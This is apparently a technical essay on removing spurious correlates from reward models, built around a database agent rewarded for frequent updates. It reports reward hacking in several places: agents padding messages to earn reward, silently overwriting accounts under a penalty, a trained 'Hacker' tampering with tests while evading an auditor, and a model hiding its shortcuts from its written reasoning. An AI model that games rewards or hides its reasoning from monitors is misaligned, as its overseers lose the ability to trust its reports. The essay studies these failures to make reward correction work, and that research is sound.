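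For the database agent, the weak point of this test is the AI judge. If the judge also favors frequent updates, the search will discard "sends many updates" as a legitimate preference, so engineers should review a sample of the features it rejects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also steered their search away from features that require major changes to an answer. A pattern spread over hours of an agent's messages might be such a feature, and the company would have to look for it by reading records.

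## Correcting the reward model

Suppose the tests show that the database agent's reward model relies on the number of updates. The invented scores from those tests fit a simple formula:

score = 1.275 + 0.375 × (warning in time) + 0.025 × (number of messages),

where "warning in time" is 1 if the agent raised the mismatched accounts before overwriting them and 0 if it didn't. A good correction would remove the last term and keep the one before it. Which methods could do that depends on what the company can supply: a measurement of the correlate, constructed examples, or a reward written by hand.

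### Subtracting what a measured correlate adds

If the company can count the correlate, the simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each unit of it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a common length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character. One value doesn't suit every reward model, because their scores have different scales. Across 33 reward models, the penalty lowered the average size of the correlation between length and score only from 0.29 to 0.21.

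Their alternative is to fit a curve:

1. Score a large batch of answers.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of answers of about that length, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Subtract that average from each answer's score.

The curve reduced the average correlation to 0.02. Combined with the penalty, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and no model lost more than about one point. Chat models trained on the corrected scores had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original scores. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

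The method treats the whole curve as bias, which is right only if true quality is unrelated to length. In the earlier linear example, informedness and updates had a correlation of 0.8, and the reward model gave weights of 0.26 to measured informedness and 0.79 to updates. A record with one more unit of updates also has 0.8 more units of informedness on average, so its average score is higher by 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 1.0. Subtracting the curve therefore leaves

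0.26 × measured informedness − 0.21 × updates.

The corrected reward model now penalises updates, because the curve included some of the credit for information.

Chat data provides evidence of this problem. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that both the penalty and the curve often lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer and raised it where the better answer was shorter. The paper's own method adjusts individual neurons linked to a bias. It reduced the biases related to length and exclamation marks without lowering overall accuracy, but on the same benchmark it increased the bias towards paragraphs.

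Other methods build the correction into training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* alternates every eight steps between training a second model and training the reward model. The second model learns to predict the score from length, and the reward model learns to fit the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a label for each pair instead of a measurement, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Labels also work for features that are hard to count, such as sycophancy. Both methods need someone to name the correlate. Forcing scores to be uncorrelated with length also has the same weakness as subtracting the curve.

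### Projecting out a direction inside the model

A reward model turns each record into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its last layer usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them, w·h. *One Bias After Another* finds the direction in *h* that corresponds to a bias and removes it. To find the direction for length, the researchers took the average *h* for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length 1. With this direction written as *p*, the correction is

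h_new = h − α (p·h) p,

where α sets how much to remove and is usually 1. The score then falls by α (p·h)(w·p), which is the amount of the feature in the record multiplied by the reward model's weight on it.

For the updates, suppose *h* has just two coordinates, measured informedness and updates, with the same weights as before, w = (0.26, 0.79). The company could build *p* from pairs that differ only in padding, which gives p = (0, 1). The projection then removes the updates term and leaves 0.26 × measured informedness. Under the earlier assumptions, training at β = 0.1 would raise true value by 2.65 instead of lowering it by 3.6.

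Comparing busy records with quiet ones from the archive would be easier but much worse. The busy records are also more informative, so the difference between the averages is proportional to (0.8, 1), which gives p ≈ (0.62, 0.78). The projection changes the weights to about −0.22 on informedness and +0.18 on updates, so the reward model now penalises informedness and still rewards updates.

With well-matched pairs, the method reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered the average on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also tested a bias against hedging. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure", and projection reduced this drop in all five reward models.

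Removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers checked whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence on questions they got right and low confidence on those they got wrong. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
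| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Projection failed for sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users' incorrect suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They conclude that the reward models represent agreement along the same directions as useful information. If a reward model represents "sent a message" and "told the user something" in much the same way, projection will fail for updates too.

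### Estimating the correlate's effect with double machine learning

*Double machine learning* estimates how much one variable affects another when many other things vary as well. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed it for economic questions such as the effect of a policy. The company could use it to estimate how much each update adds to the score:

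1. Predict the number of updates in each record from everything else the company knows about it, such as the type of job, the engineer's role and whether the agent gave a warning in time.
2. Predict the score from the same information.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, leaving the part of each that the other information doesn't explain.
4. Fit a line through these leftovers. Its slope is Σ(leftover updates × leftover score) / Σ(leftover updates)².

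The company would fit the predictions on one half of the records and compute the leftovers on the other, then swap the halves and average the two slopes. This step, called *cross-fitting*, prevents overfitted predictions from distorting the slope. The predictions don't have to be very accurate, because the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. If each is off by a tenth of a unit, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

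In the linear example, the slope is 0.79 if the company's other information includes a measure of how well each record informs the user. Subtracting 0.79 per unit of updates then removes the reward model's reliance on updates without changing the credit it gives for information. If the company leaves that measure out, the slope is 1.0, and the method has the same error as the calibration curve.

More generally, the slope is right only if the leftover variation in updates is as good as random, which none of the four steps can check. The method also needs some leftover variation, so it can't estimate the slope if the other information predicts the number of updates perfectly.

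The company could instead apply the method to the raters' choices to learn how much they like updates for their own sake. It would need an accurate measure of informedness. With the noisy measure from the earlier example, it would get 0.79 instead of the true 0.2. Choices are also harder to analyse than scores, because the logistic function makes the relationship between a preference and a yes-or-no answer nonlinear. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model* (2020) explains that this makes general machine-learning methods substantially harder to use and offers a more complicated procedure.

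### How a penalty can silence real warnings

The company might respond to the agent's sixty messages per job by penalising every message, but reporting a real problem also takes messages. Suppose dealing properly with the 312 accounts takes five messages: the warning, a question about which version to keep, two answers to the engineer's follow-up questions and a confirmation. The formula at the start of this section gives these results.

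| Penalty per message | Score gained by forty empty updates | Score gained by raising the mismatch | Effect on the odds of raising it at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0 | +0.5 | multiplied by about 150 |
| 0.025 | 0 | +0.375 | multiplied by about 43 |
| 0.125 | −4.0 | −0.125 | divided by about 3.5 |

With the largest penalty, the agent learns to overwrite the accounts without sending a message. This is *overcorrection*, in which removing a feature that carried real information makes behaviour worse. If the company judges the penalty by how many messages the agent sends, the third row will look like a success.

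Any penalty between 0.025 and 0.1 would stop the chatter but not this warning. The range is narrower for smaller problems. If a warning earned only 0.1 points and also took five messages, the agent would stop giving it once the penalty exceeded 0.045.

The calibration curve causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose informedness and updates still have a correlation of 0.8 under the starting policy, because informing the user usually takes messages. At β = 0.1, training on the curve-corrected score would raise informedness by 0.95 units, compared with 2.65 units if the correction removed only the direct credit for updates.

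The obvious remedy is to penalise only routine messages. A person or another model would then have to decide which messages are routine, and an agent could learn to make routine messages look like news. Even a rough distinction would be better than penalising every message, because the five messages about the accounts are easy to tell apart from "still running tests".

### Training on constructed pairs

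If the company can generate examples, it can retrain the reward model on pairs that show what should and shouldn't matter. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, called Crome, does this without a list of correlates. A language model first names the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then produces two kinds of pair:

- *Causal pairs* contain an answer and a version that is better or worse in one of those qualities, labelled accordingly. For the database agent, the worse version could move the warning to after the overwrite while keeping the number of messages the same.
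- *Neutral pairs* attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. The company could present two records of the database job as attempts to redesign its home page. Neither is any use for that, so the one with more messages should not score higher.

For ties, the training loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Crome keeps only the constructed pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

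The version of Crome that compares two answers directly, built on Gemma 2 9B, raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. Most of the gain came from safety (77.5% to 87.1%) and reasoning (85.9% to 94.4%). An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 82.5% overall. On a second benchmark, which alters answers without changing their meaning, Crome did better than that method on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But in the version that scores each answer separately, the earlier method was more accurate on difficult chat questions (69.2% versus 65.8%).

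Crome's theory assumes that changing a good quality doesn't change its correlates. That assumption fails for the database agent, because adding a warning also adds a message. Neutral pairs are meant to help by including answers that the language model has already improved or worsened. But a flexible reward model could satisfy them by giving all irrelevant records the same score, and still reward chatter in relevant ones. Pairs of relevant records that differ only in padding would prevent this. Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of this kind for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, with similar content in each answer.

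*RewardExplainer* uses a different kind of pair to remove the biases it finds. It adds the biased feature to the *rejected* answer and keeps the original label. The company would take the record that silently overwrote the accounts, add forty empty updates and train the reward model to keep scoring it below the record with the warning. This label is easier to defend than a tie, because it is right even if updates have a small value. But if the padding always appears in the losing record, the reward model can learn to penalize updates, so the company should add the same padding to the winning record in about half the pairs.

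### Splitting the model's internal representation

When the company can neither name the correlate nor construct good examples, it can try to divide the reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the score and a part that should not.

Yang and colleagues call their version CausalRM. It turns *h* into two shorter lists of numbers, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and trains four things together:

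1. The reward model predicts the raters' choices from the causal list alone.
2. A penalty limits how much information the causal list can hold, so that it keeps only what helps with those predictions.
3. A decoder reconstructs *h* from both lists, which discourages the model from discarding information altogether.
4. A separate predictor, the *adversary*, tries to predict the choices from the non-causal list. Training changes that list to make the adversary fail.

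Compared with a standard reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 67.9% to 70.1% on familiar data and from 83.0% to 85.6% on new data. Gains in dialogue were similar, but accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

In the most relevant experiment, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, so that the phrase correlated with being chosen. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7.

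It is unclear why this works. The planted phrase and the number of updates both predict the raters' choices, so the adversary would push them out of the non-causal list, and the decoder would then favor keeping them in the causal one. The limit on the causal list may explain most of the benefit, since an older method that relies on such a limit lost only 4.0 points. Such a limit removes features that add little to the predictions. In the earlier linear example, updates predicted approval better than measured informedness did, so a tight limit could remove informedness and keep updates.

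Lu and colleagues start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Features that vary between answers to the same prompt, such as wordiness, should average out. The decoder's error, s, is lower when an answer is closer to the prompt. During training, the usual difference in scores is replaced by

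(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k (s_chosen − s_rejected),

where k sets the strength of the correction. In effect, this subtracts k × s from each answer's reward.

RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but it was close to chance at distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones. So it can detect some distracting style, but being on topic is a weak predictor of which answer people prefer.

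The theory requires the distracting features to be independent of the prompt and to add to the answer's representation separately from its content. The first condition fails if risky jobs lead to more updates. The method also has trouble with safety, since refusing a harmful request can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch the correction off when the chosen answer's error is too far above the rejected one's. For the database agent, a record of the agent silently overwriting the accounts is as clearly about a database migration as a record of it warning the user, so the decoder would help little.

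### Using unlabelled records from other jobs

A company often has labels for one kind of job and only unlabelled records for another. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, present DIAL, a method that uses both. It trains the reward model on the labelled comparisons while a second component, the *critic*, measures how far apart the two sets of records are in the model's internal representation. Training then changes the representation to shrink that distance, so that what distinguishes good from bad in the labelled set also does so in the unlabelled set.

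Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It rose from 84.5% to 92.0% when the researchers had only ten labelled examples and a large unlabelled set.

Another test of DIAL checks whether a reward model has learned the wrong reward. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the task is to pick the odd one out. If the labelled questions always contain four fruits, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" answers them all correctly. An ordinary reward model trained on such questions often did no better than chance (20%) when the main category changed. DIAL did much better, although it saw no labels for the new categories.

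Wu and Choudhury point out a way this correction could still fail. Suppose the labelled questions have four fruits and one vegetable, and the unlabelled ones have four vegetables and one fruit. The model could make the two sets look alike by matching fruits with fruits and vegetables with vegetables, and still keep the rule "not a fruit". Wu and Choudhury recommend more varied unlabelled data.

Another problem arises with the database agent if the labelled records often contain timely warnings and the new agent's records rarely do. The two sets should then look different, and making them match could erase the difference between warning the user and staying silent. The company should therefore use this method only where good and bad records are about equally common in both sets.

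### Repairing a hand-written reward

The company might instead write its own reward, such as 0.1 points for each message sent shortly before an irreversible step. An agent could exploit this rule by sending sixty messages at that point. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repair such a rule by repeating four steps:

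1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as an older agent that behaves acceptably.
3. Learn a correction that, when added to the original rule, agrees with their choices.
4. Train again on the corrected reward.

Suppose the new agent sends sixty such messages without mentioning the accounts, and the older one sends fourteen, including the warning. The rule gives them 6.0 and 1.4 points, but the engineers prefer the older agent's run. To rank that run higher, the correction must shift the difference between the scores by more than 4.6 points. It could raise the older agent's score or lower the new agent's.

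When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the training loss favours lowering the reward of the worse run. Besides fitting the preferences, the loss penalises any correction to the preferred run when the ranking was wrong, and any correction to either run when the ranking was correct. This makes sense if the hand-written reward is too generous, as it is in most known cases of reward hacking. If the hand-written reward instead fails to reward something good, these penalties hinder the correction, so the researchers weaken them over time.

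On benchmarks designed to produce reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer preferences to reach good performance than learning a reward from scratch, and it consistently did better than other ways of repairing a reward. It still depends on the raters, because if engineers preferred the busy run, their choice would match the faulty rule and the method would leave the rule unchanged.

### Assumptions the data cannot check

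Many of these methods use causal language, which can make them sound more certain than they are, since a part of a representation can be called "causal" without being so. As *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* explains, observational data, however plentiful, can't in general show what would happen under an intervention without further assumptions about what causes what. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that look for hidden causes in text.

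In the linear example, the right correction depends heavily on these assumptions. With the same archive, the right amount to subtract per unit of updates is 1.0 if informedness is unrelated to updates, 0.79 if the company has recorded everything else that matters, and nothing if updates themselves account for all the weight they receive. As before, the uncorrected weights would be the most accurate on held-out comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found with their adversarial model that a more sophisticated design doesn't solve this problem either.

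A defender of these methods could reply that ordinary training also makes assumptions but leaves them unstated. Stating the assumptions is useful because some can then be tested. The company can pad a few hundred records and check whether the corrected score still changes, or randomise how many routine messages each rater sees.

A little randomised data can also make a large confounded archive safer to use. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) trains a model on such an archive to predict people's responses, then uses a small randomised set to correct the model's errors. The combined method still worked well even when the researchers reversed all of the predictive model's training data, while a method that used only the predictions got much worse.

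Randomisation has to change the attribute whose effect is being measured. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* suggests measuring the effect of an answer's quality by randomly assigning templates that set its format. This requires the templates to affect people's preferences only through quality, which seems backwards because the templates change format. They would be better suited to measuring how much people like the format.

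Every correction described here also includes a decision about whether to reward updates that people simply enjoy, even if that decision is implicit in a tie label or in the choice of what to subtract.

### Choosing a method

| What the company has | Method to try | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A count of routine messages, and padding tests showing what each adds | Fixed penalty on those messages | The penalty is too large or also covers real warnings |
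| A measured correlate that is unrelated to true quality | Calibration curve (Huang and colleagues) | Informative records tend to contain more updates |
| Padded and unpadded copies, and access to the model's internals | Projection (*One Bias After Another*) | The same direction also carries useful information |
| A measured correlate and good records of everything else that matters | Double machine learning (Chernozhukov and colleagues) | Something unrecorded affects both updates and scores |
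| A clear description of good behaviour and a reliable way to edit records | Constructed pairs (*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*) | Edits change other things, or padding appears only in losing records |
| No named correlate and no reliable edits | Split representation (Yang and colleagues; Lu and colleagues) | The correlate predicts the labels better than the intended value does |
| Labels for some jobs and unlabelled records for others | Domain-invariant training (Wu and Choudhury) | Good behaviour is much rarer in one set than in the other |
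| A hand-written reward and an older agent that behaves acceptably | Preference-based repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Raters prefer the behaviour that exploits the rule |

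## Checking the trained agent, and why fixing one bias can create another

A corrected reward model can pass every test described so far and still produce a worse agent, because those tests use existing records and training produces new ones. Suppose the company removes the credit for updates, and the retrained agent sends five messages per job instead of sixty. It might now announce "Migration complete" without checking that it is, because a confident tone still earns credit and cautious progress reports no longer do.

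*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, calls this failure *bias substitution*, meaning that removing one unwanted feature from the reward pushes the agent towards another. Developers can easily miss it because they usually measure a correction on a fixed audit distribution, while users encounter the correction's effects on the *policy distribution*, the behaviours the agent produces after training against that reward model.

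### Five possible outcomes

To classify a correction, the company would train two agents from the same starting policy with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. It would then compare the agents' average true reward and their averages on every spurious feature except the one it corrected. A feature is *spurious* here if it makes no difference to the expected true reward when the job and all the other listed features are held fixed.

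| True reward | Other spurious features | Outcome | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | Success | Fewer empty messages and more timely warnings |
| Rises | At least one changes | Success with side effects | More timely warnings, but also more flattery |
| Falls or stays the same | At least one changes | Substitution | Fewer timely warnings and more unchecked claims of success |
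| Falls | No change | Overcorrection | Fewer messages of every kind, including warnings |
| Stays the same | No change | No effect | Fewer status lines, with the user no better or worse off |

Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within a margin of error as no change, because no real measurement comes out at exactly zero. Their definition of a side effect includes changes in either direction, so a correction that happened to make the agent less flattering would also count as having one.

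Whether the correction works can depend on which audit records the company uses to estimate it. Using records rated by engineers may give a different amount to subtract per update than using records rated by an AI judge, and one amount may work while the other overcorrects.

### What a fixed test set can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove two theorems about these outcomes. For the impossibility theorem, they hold fixed the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the list of features, β and the audit distribution. They construct four starting policies, one for each outcome of training on the corrected reward: success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. Any score calculated from the audit distribution is identical in all four cases because its inputs are the same. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length, and to public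 benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. It holds even if the company knows the true reward of every record in the test set.

According to the sufficiency theorem, the company can identify the outcome if it adds the behaviour of the two trained agents, the true reward of that behaviour, and a correct list of the spurious features.

Both results assume that training finds the best policy for the given β, and that rewards and features are bounded. They also assume that no listed feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. That last condition often holds only roughly; for example, an agent that sends no messages can't vary its tone.

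The impossibility theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but not that they usually do, and its proof relies on an artificial case with normal distributions. Lamparth and colleagues cite some evidence that the problem also occurs in practice, a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. The sufficiency theorem is nearly true by definition, since it relies on the same two quantities that define the outcomes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

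### An example with correlated features

A small calculation shows how the starting policy can decide the outcome. Let the reward model's score be

0.5 × updates + 0.25 × confidence + informedness,

with each feature in standard deviations, and let the true reward be informedness alone. The company removes the updates term. For normally distributed features, training moves each average by that feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing the updates term therefore changes each average by −0.5/β times the feature's correlation with updates. With β = 0.5, the change is simply the correlation with its sign reversed.

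The table assumes that confidence and informedness are uncorrelated. Each row is a different starting policy.

| Correlation of updates with confidence | Correlation of updates with informedness | Change in confidence | Change in informedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
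| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the substitution row, agents that send many updates tend to sound less confident. Before the correction, the credit for updates lowered confidence by exactly as much as the credit for confidence raised it. Once the company removes the credit for updates, confidence rises by half a standard deviation. The score's weight on confidence stays at 0.25, so a test of the reward model's reliance on confidence would show no change.

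The company could estimate these correlations by sampling records from its own starting policy, and in this linear example they would be enough to predict the outcome. They would also be a fair guide to gentle training of a real agent, but strong training produces behaviour too rare to appear in such a sample.

The overcorrection row makes the correction look worse than it is. The corrected score is closer to the true reward than the original score was, yet informedness ends 2.0 standard deviations above its starting level, compared with 2.3 under the original score. This happens because removing a term from the score also weakens training as a whole. The corrected agent ends at a KL divergence of 2.1 from its starting policy, compared with 3.2 for the uncorrected agent. If the company lowered the corrected agent's β until both agents had moved equally far, the corrected agent's informedness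 would reach about 2.5. Lamparth and colleagues likewise distinguish a correction that rescaling the reward can repair from one that has removed real information. The company should therefore compare the agents both at the same β and at the same distance from the starting policy.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* tests whether substitution happens in ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that did so well on hard pairs. Training ran for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with β = 0.02. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. From each score they subtracted

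λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and they repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
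| Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice | No change | No change |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model became more confident and got more questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A company that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty was a success.

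The experiment doesn't settle why this happened. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Deleting phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" is also one of the easiest ways to shorten an answer. Accuracy may have dropped because short answers leave less room for reasoning. The penalty was also severe. At about four characters per token, even λ = 4 subtracts roughly ten times as much per character as the common length penalty described earlier, although the scores of different reward models aren't directly comparable. The effects may be smaller with gentler penalties or larger models.

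*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) also shows how much the strength of a correction matters. The researchers trained a policy on scores from a frozen scoring model and varied only how much of a length-correction curve they applied. Answers became 35.2% shorter with no correction and 33.6% longer with the full correction. The two intermediate strengths changed length by −4.2% and +12.8%. The paper treats both the shortening and the lengthening as exploitation of the reward, because neither made an answer more likely to be correct. The researchers could not have learned how much each policy would change answer length by testing the corrected scores on old answers.

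### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to re-test two published corrections for length, the calibration curve and the projection method, on five reward models.

The curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. But among answers to the same prompt, it left the four most advanced reward models tending to give longer answers lower scores, and in three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation had been. On school maths questions, it left all five models tending to give longer answers higher scores, and in those same four the correlation was stronger than before.

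Results for the quality of the selected answers were mixed. Length-adjusted win rates fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others, and maths accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than the margin of error. They could be due to overcorrection or substitution, but the re-test didn't measure the features needed to tell which.

Projection did better, and true reward rose for four of the five reward models. But it can increase bias in a reward model that has little to begin with. In one result from *One Bias After Another*, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after projection, in a model whose developers had already trained it to avoid length bias. In two similar cases, projection made no significant difference.

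A survey in *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that developers rarely look for such problems. Of 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models, none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only in the re-test. Another twelve reported that trained policies improved, but did not track other features from a stated list. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward on trained policies. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policies sounded, which a length penalty is likely to affect.

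This standard is demanding, and most of the surveyed corrections may well have helped. Lamparth and Daniel Fein, the first author of the projection method, worked on both papers, so the survey isn't an attack on rival methods.

### Biases that are linked

Substitution is more likely when unwanted features are correlated with each other. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether length and sycophancy are correlated, using posts from r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and eight language models wrote 14,375 open-ended responses. Responses that an AI judge classified as siding with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

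A length penalty could therefore favour telling people that they did nothing wrong. But the link did not extend to the models' yes-or-no verdicts, which the researchers collected separately. In the length-penalty experiment, the model also did not become significantly more likely to flip its answers to suit the user. The correlation shows where one bias could replace another, but it does not show that this happened.

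Exploits can also spread from one task to another when no bias has been corrected. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A Hacker trained only to cheat on coding tasks, for example by tampering with the tests, also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it received no direct reward for sycophancy. The spread sped up after the cheating on code levelled off.

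In the same project, the researchers trained a classifier called the Auditor to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activity. When they trained a new policy, they multiplied each answer's reward by the Auditor's estimate that the answer was genuine, raised to a chosen power. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training raised the rate of sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the Auditor raised it only to 36.4% and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress others, so it might catch a substitution that nobody had listed.

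The multiplication can raise an exploit's reward, because preference labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale and scores can be negative. If an exploit scores −2 and the Auditor is sure that it is an exploit, its reward rises to almost zero. The company would have to shift all its scores above zero before multiplying.

Penalizing what a model writes can produce a more worrying substitution. In a small training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

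### What the averages can miss

A company that follows this advice can still miss changes in the agent's behaviour. It can only track the features it has listed, so a good result means only that no substitution occurred among those features. Averages can also stay the same while behaviour changes. If an agent used to send fourteen updates in every job and now sends none in half of them and twenty-eight in the rest, its average is still fourteen.

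Another weak point is that the company has to estimate the true reward. The length-penalty experiment used accuracy on trivia questions as a proxy for everything people want from an answer. For the database agent, the company needs a measure that doesn't come from the reward model or from raters who share the original raters' preference for a busy feed.

Updates are hard to classify under this scheme. They sometimes carry real information, so the definition may not count them as spurious, and a shift towards them would then not count as substitution. If the company corrected a bias towards confident tone and the agent went back to sending sixty messages, the classification could miss the substitution. Counting routine messages separately from those that affect a decision would largely solve this problem.

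Finally, all the experiments used chat answers and short test questions. The theory treats an answer as a single choice, and a complete job record can formally count as one, but an agent that works for hours has many more ways to shift its behaviour.

### Test jobs for the database agent

The company's existing comparisons mostly come from jobs in which sending an update was harmless. To find out which goal the corrected agent has learned, the company needs jobs in which sending updates and keeping the user informed call for different behaviour.

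| Situation | Set-up | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Updates cost attention | The engineer is dealing with an outage, and every message sets off her phone | Sends only what she needs to decide, and saves the rest for the final report |
| One silent problem matters more than ten reports | The log contains ten harmless warnings, but the 312 mismatched accounts show up only if the agent compares the databases | Asks about the accounts before overwriting any of them |
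| The user asks for quiet, and nothing goes wrong | "Don't message me until it's finished" | Sends one report at the end |
| The user asks for quiet, and the accounts differ | The same instruction, with the 312 accounts | Keeps both versions of the accounts and describes the problem in the final report |
| A check fails to finish | The test of the backup times out | Says that it could not confirm the backup |
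| The user orders a stop | The order arrives halfway through, with forty updates still to send | Stops, and leaves the databases in a safe state |

The scoring has to reflect how serious each problem is. An agent that reports the ten harmless warnings and misses the accounts has found 10 of the 11 problems (91%), so a simple count would make it look thorough. It would be better for engineers to estimate beforehand how much damage each problem would do if nobody noticed it. The scoring also has to account for interruptions. If an engineer needs two minutes to recover from each one, sixty messages use up two hours of the day.

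The company must also decide when an agent may message an engineer who has asked for quiet. Setting the accounts aside works because the decision about them can wait. If the disk were about to fill up and corrupt both databases, most engineers would want a message even if they had asked for quiet. The company should write down the rule for interrupting before testing, or it may excuse whatever the agent did.

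After each job, a tester should ask the agent direct questions, such as "Did any accounts differ?", and compare its answers with the databases. The company should also vary the details and keep these jobs out of training. If the mismatch always involved customer accounts, the agent could learn to check only customer accounts.

### What to measure before and after a correction

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends four practices to anyone who claims to have fixed a bias:

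1. Test behaviour that the corrected reward model has selected or trained, and report the change in true reward.
2. Track the other unwanted features in that behaviour, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the scores before and after the correction. Doubling every score leaves all the rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and check that the result doesn't depend on constants added to all the scores for a given prompt.

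The company can first check the database agent with best-of-n sampling, which takes little compute. The starting policy attempts each test job sixteen times, and the company compares the records that the original and corrected reward models rank highest. This can catch a bad correction before any training. But picking the best of sixteen moves behaviour by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, which is less than either agent moved in the earlier example. A good result therefore doesn't guarantee that longer training will be safe. The company next does short training runs, with several random seeds for each starting policy.

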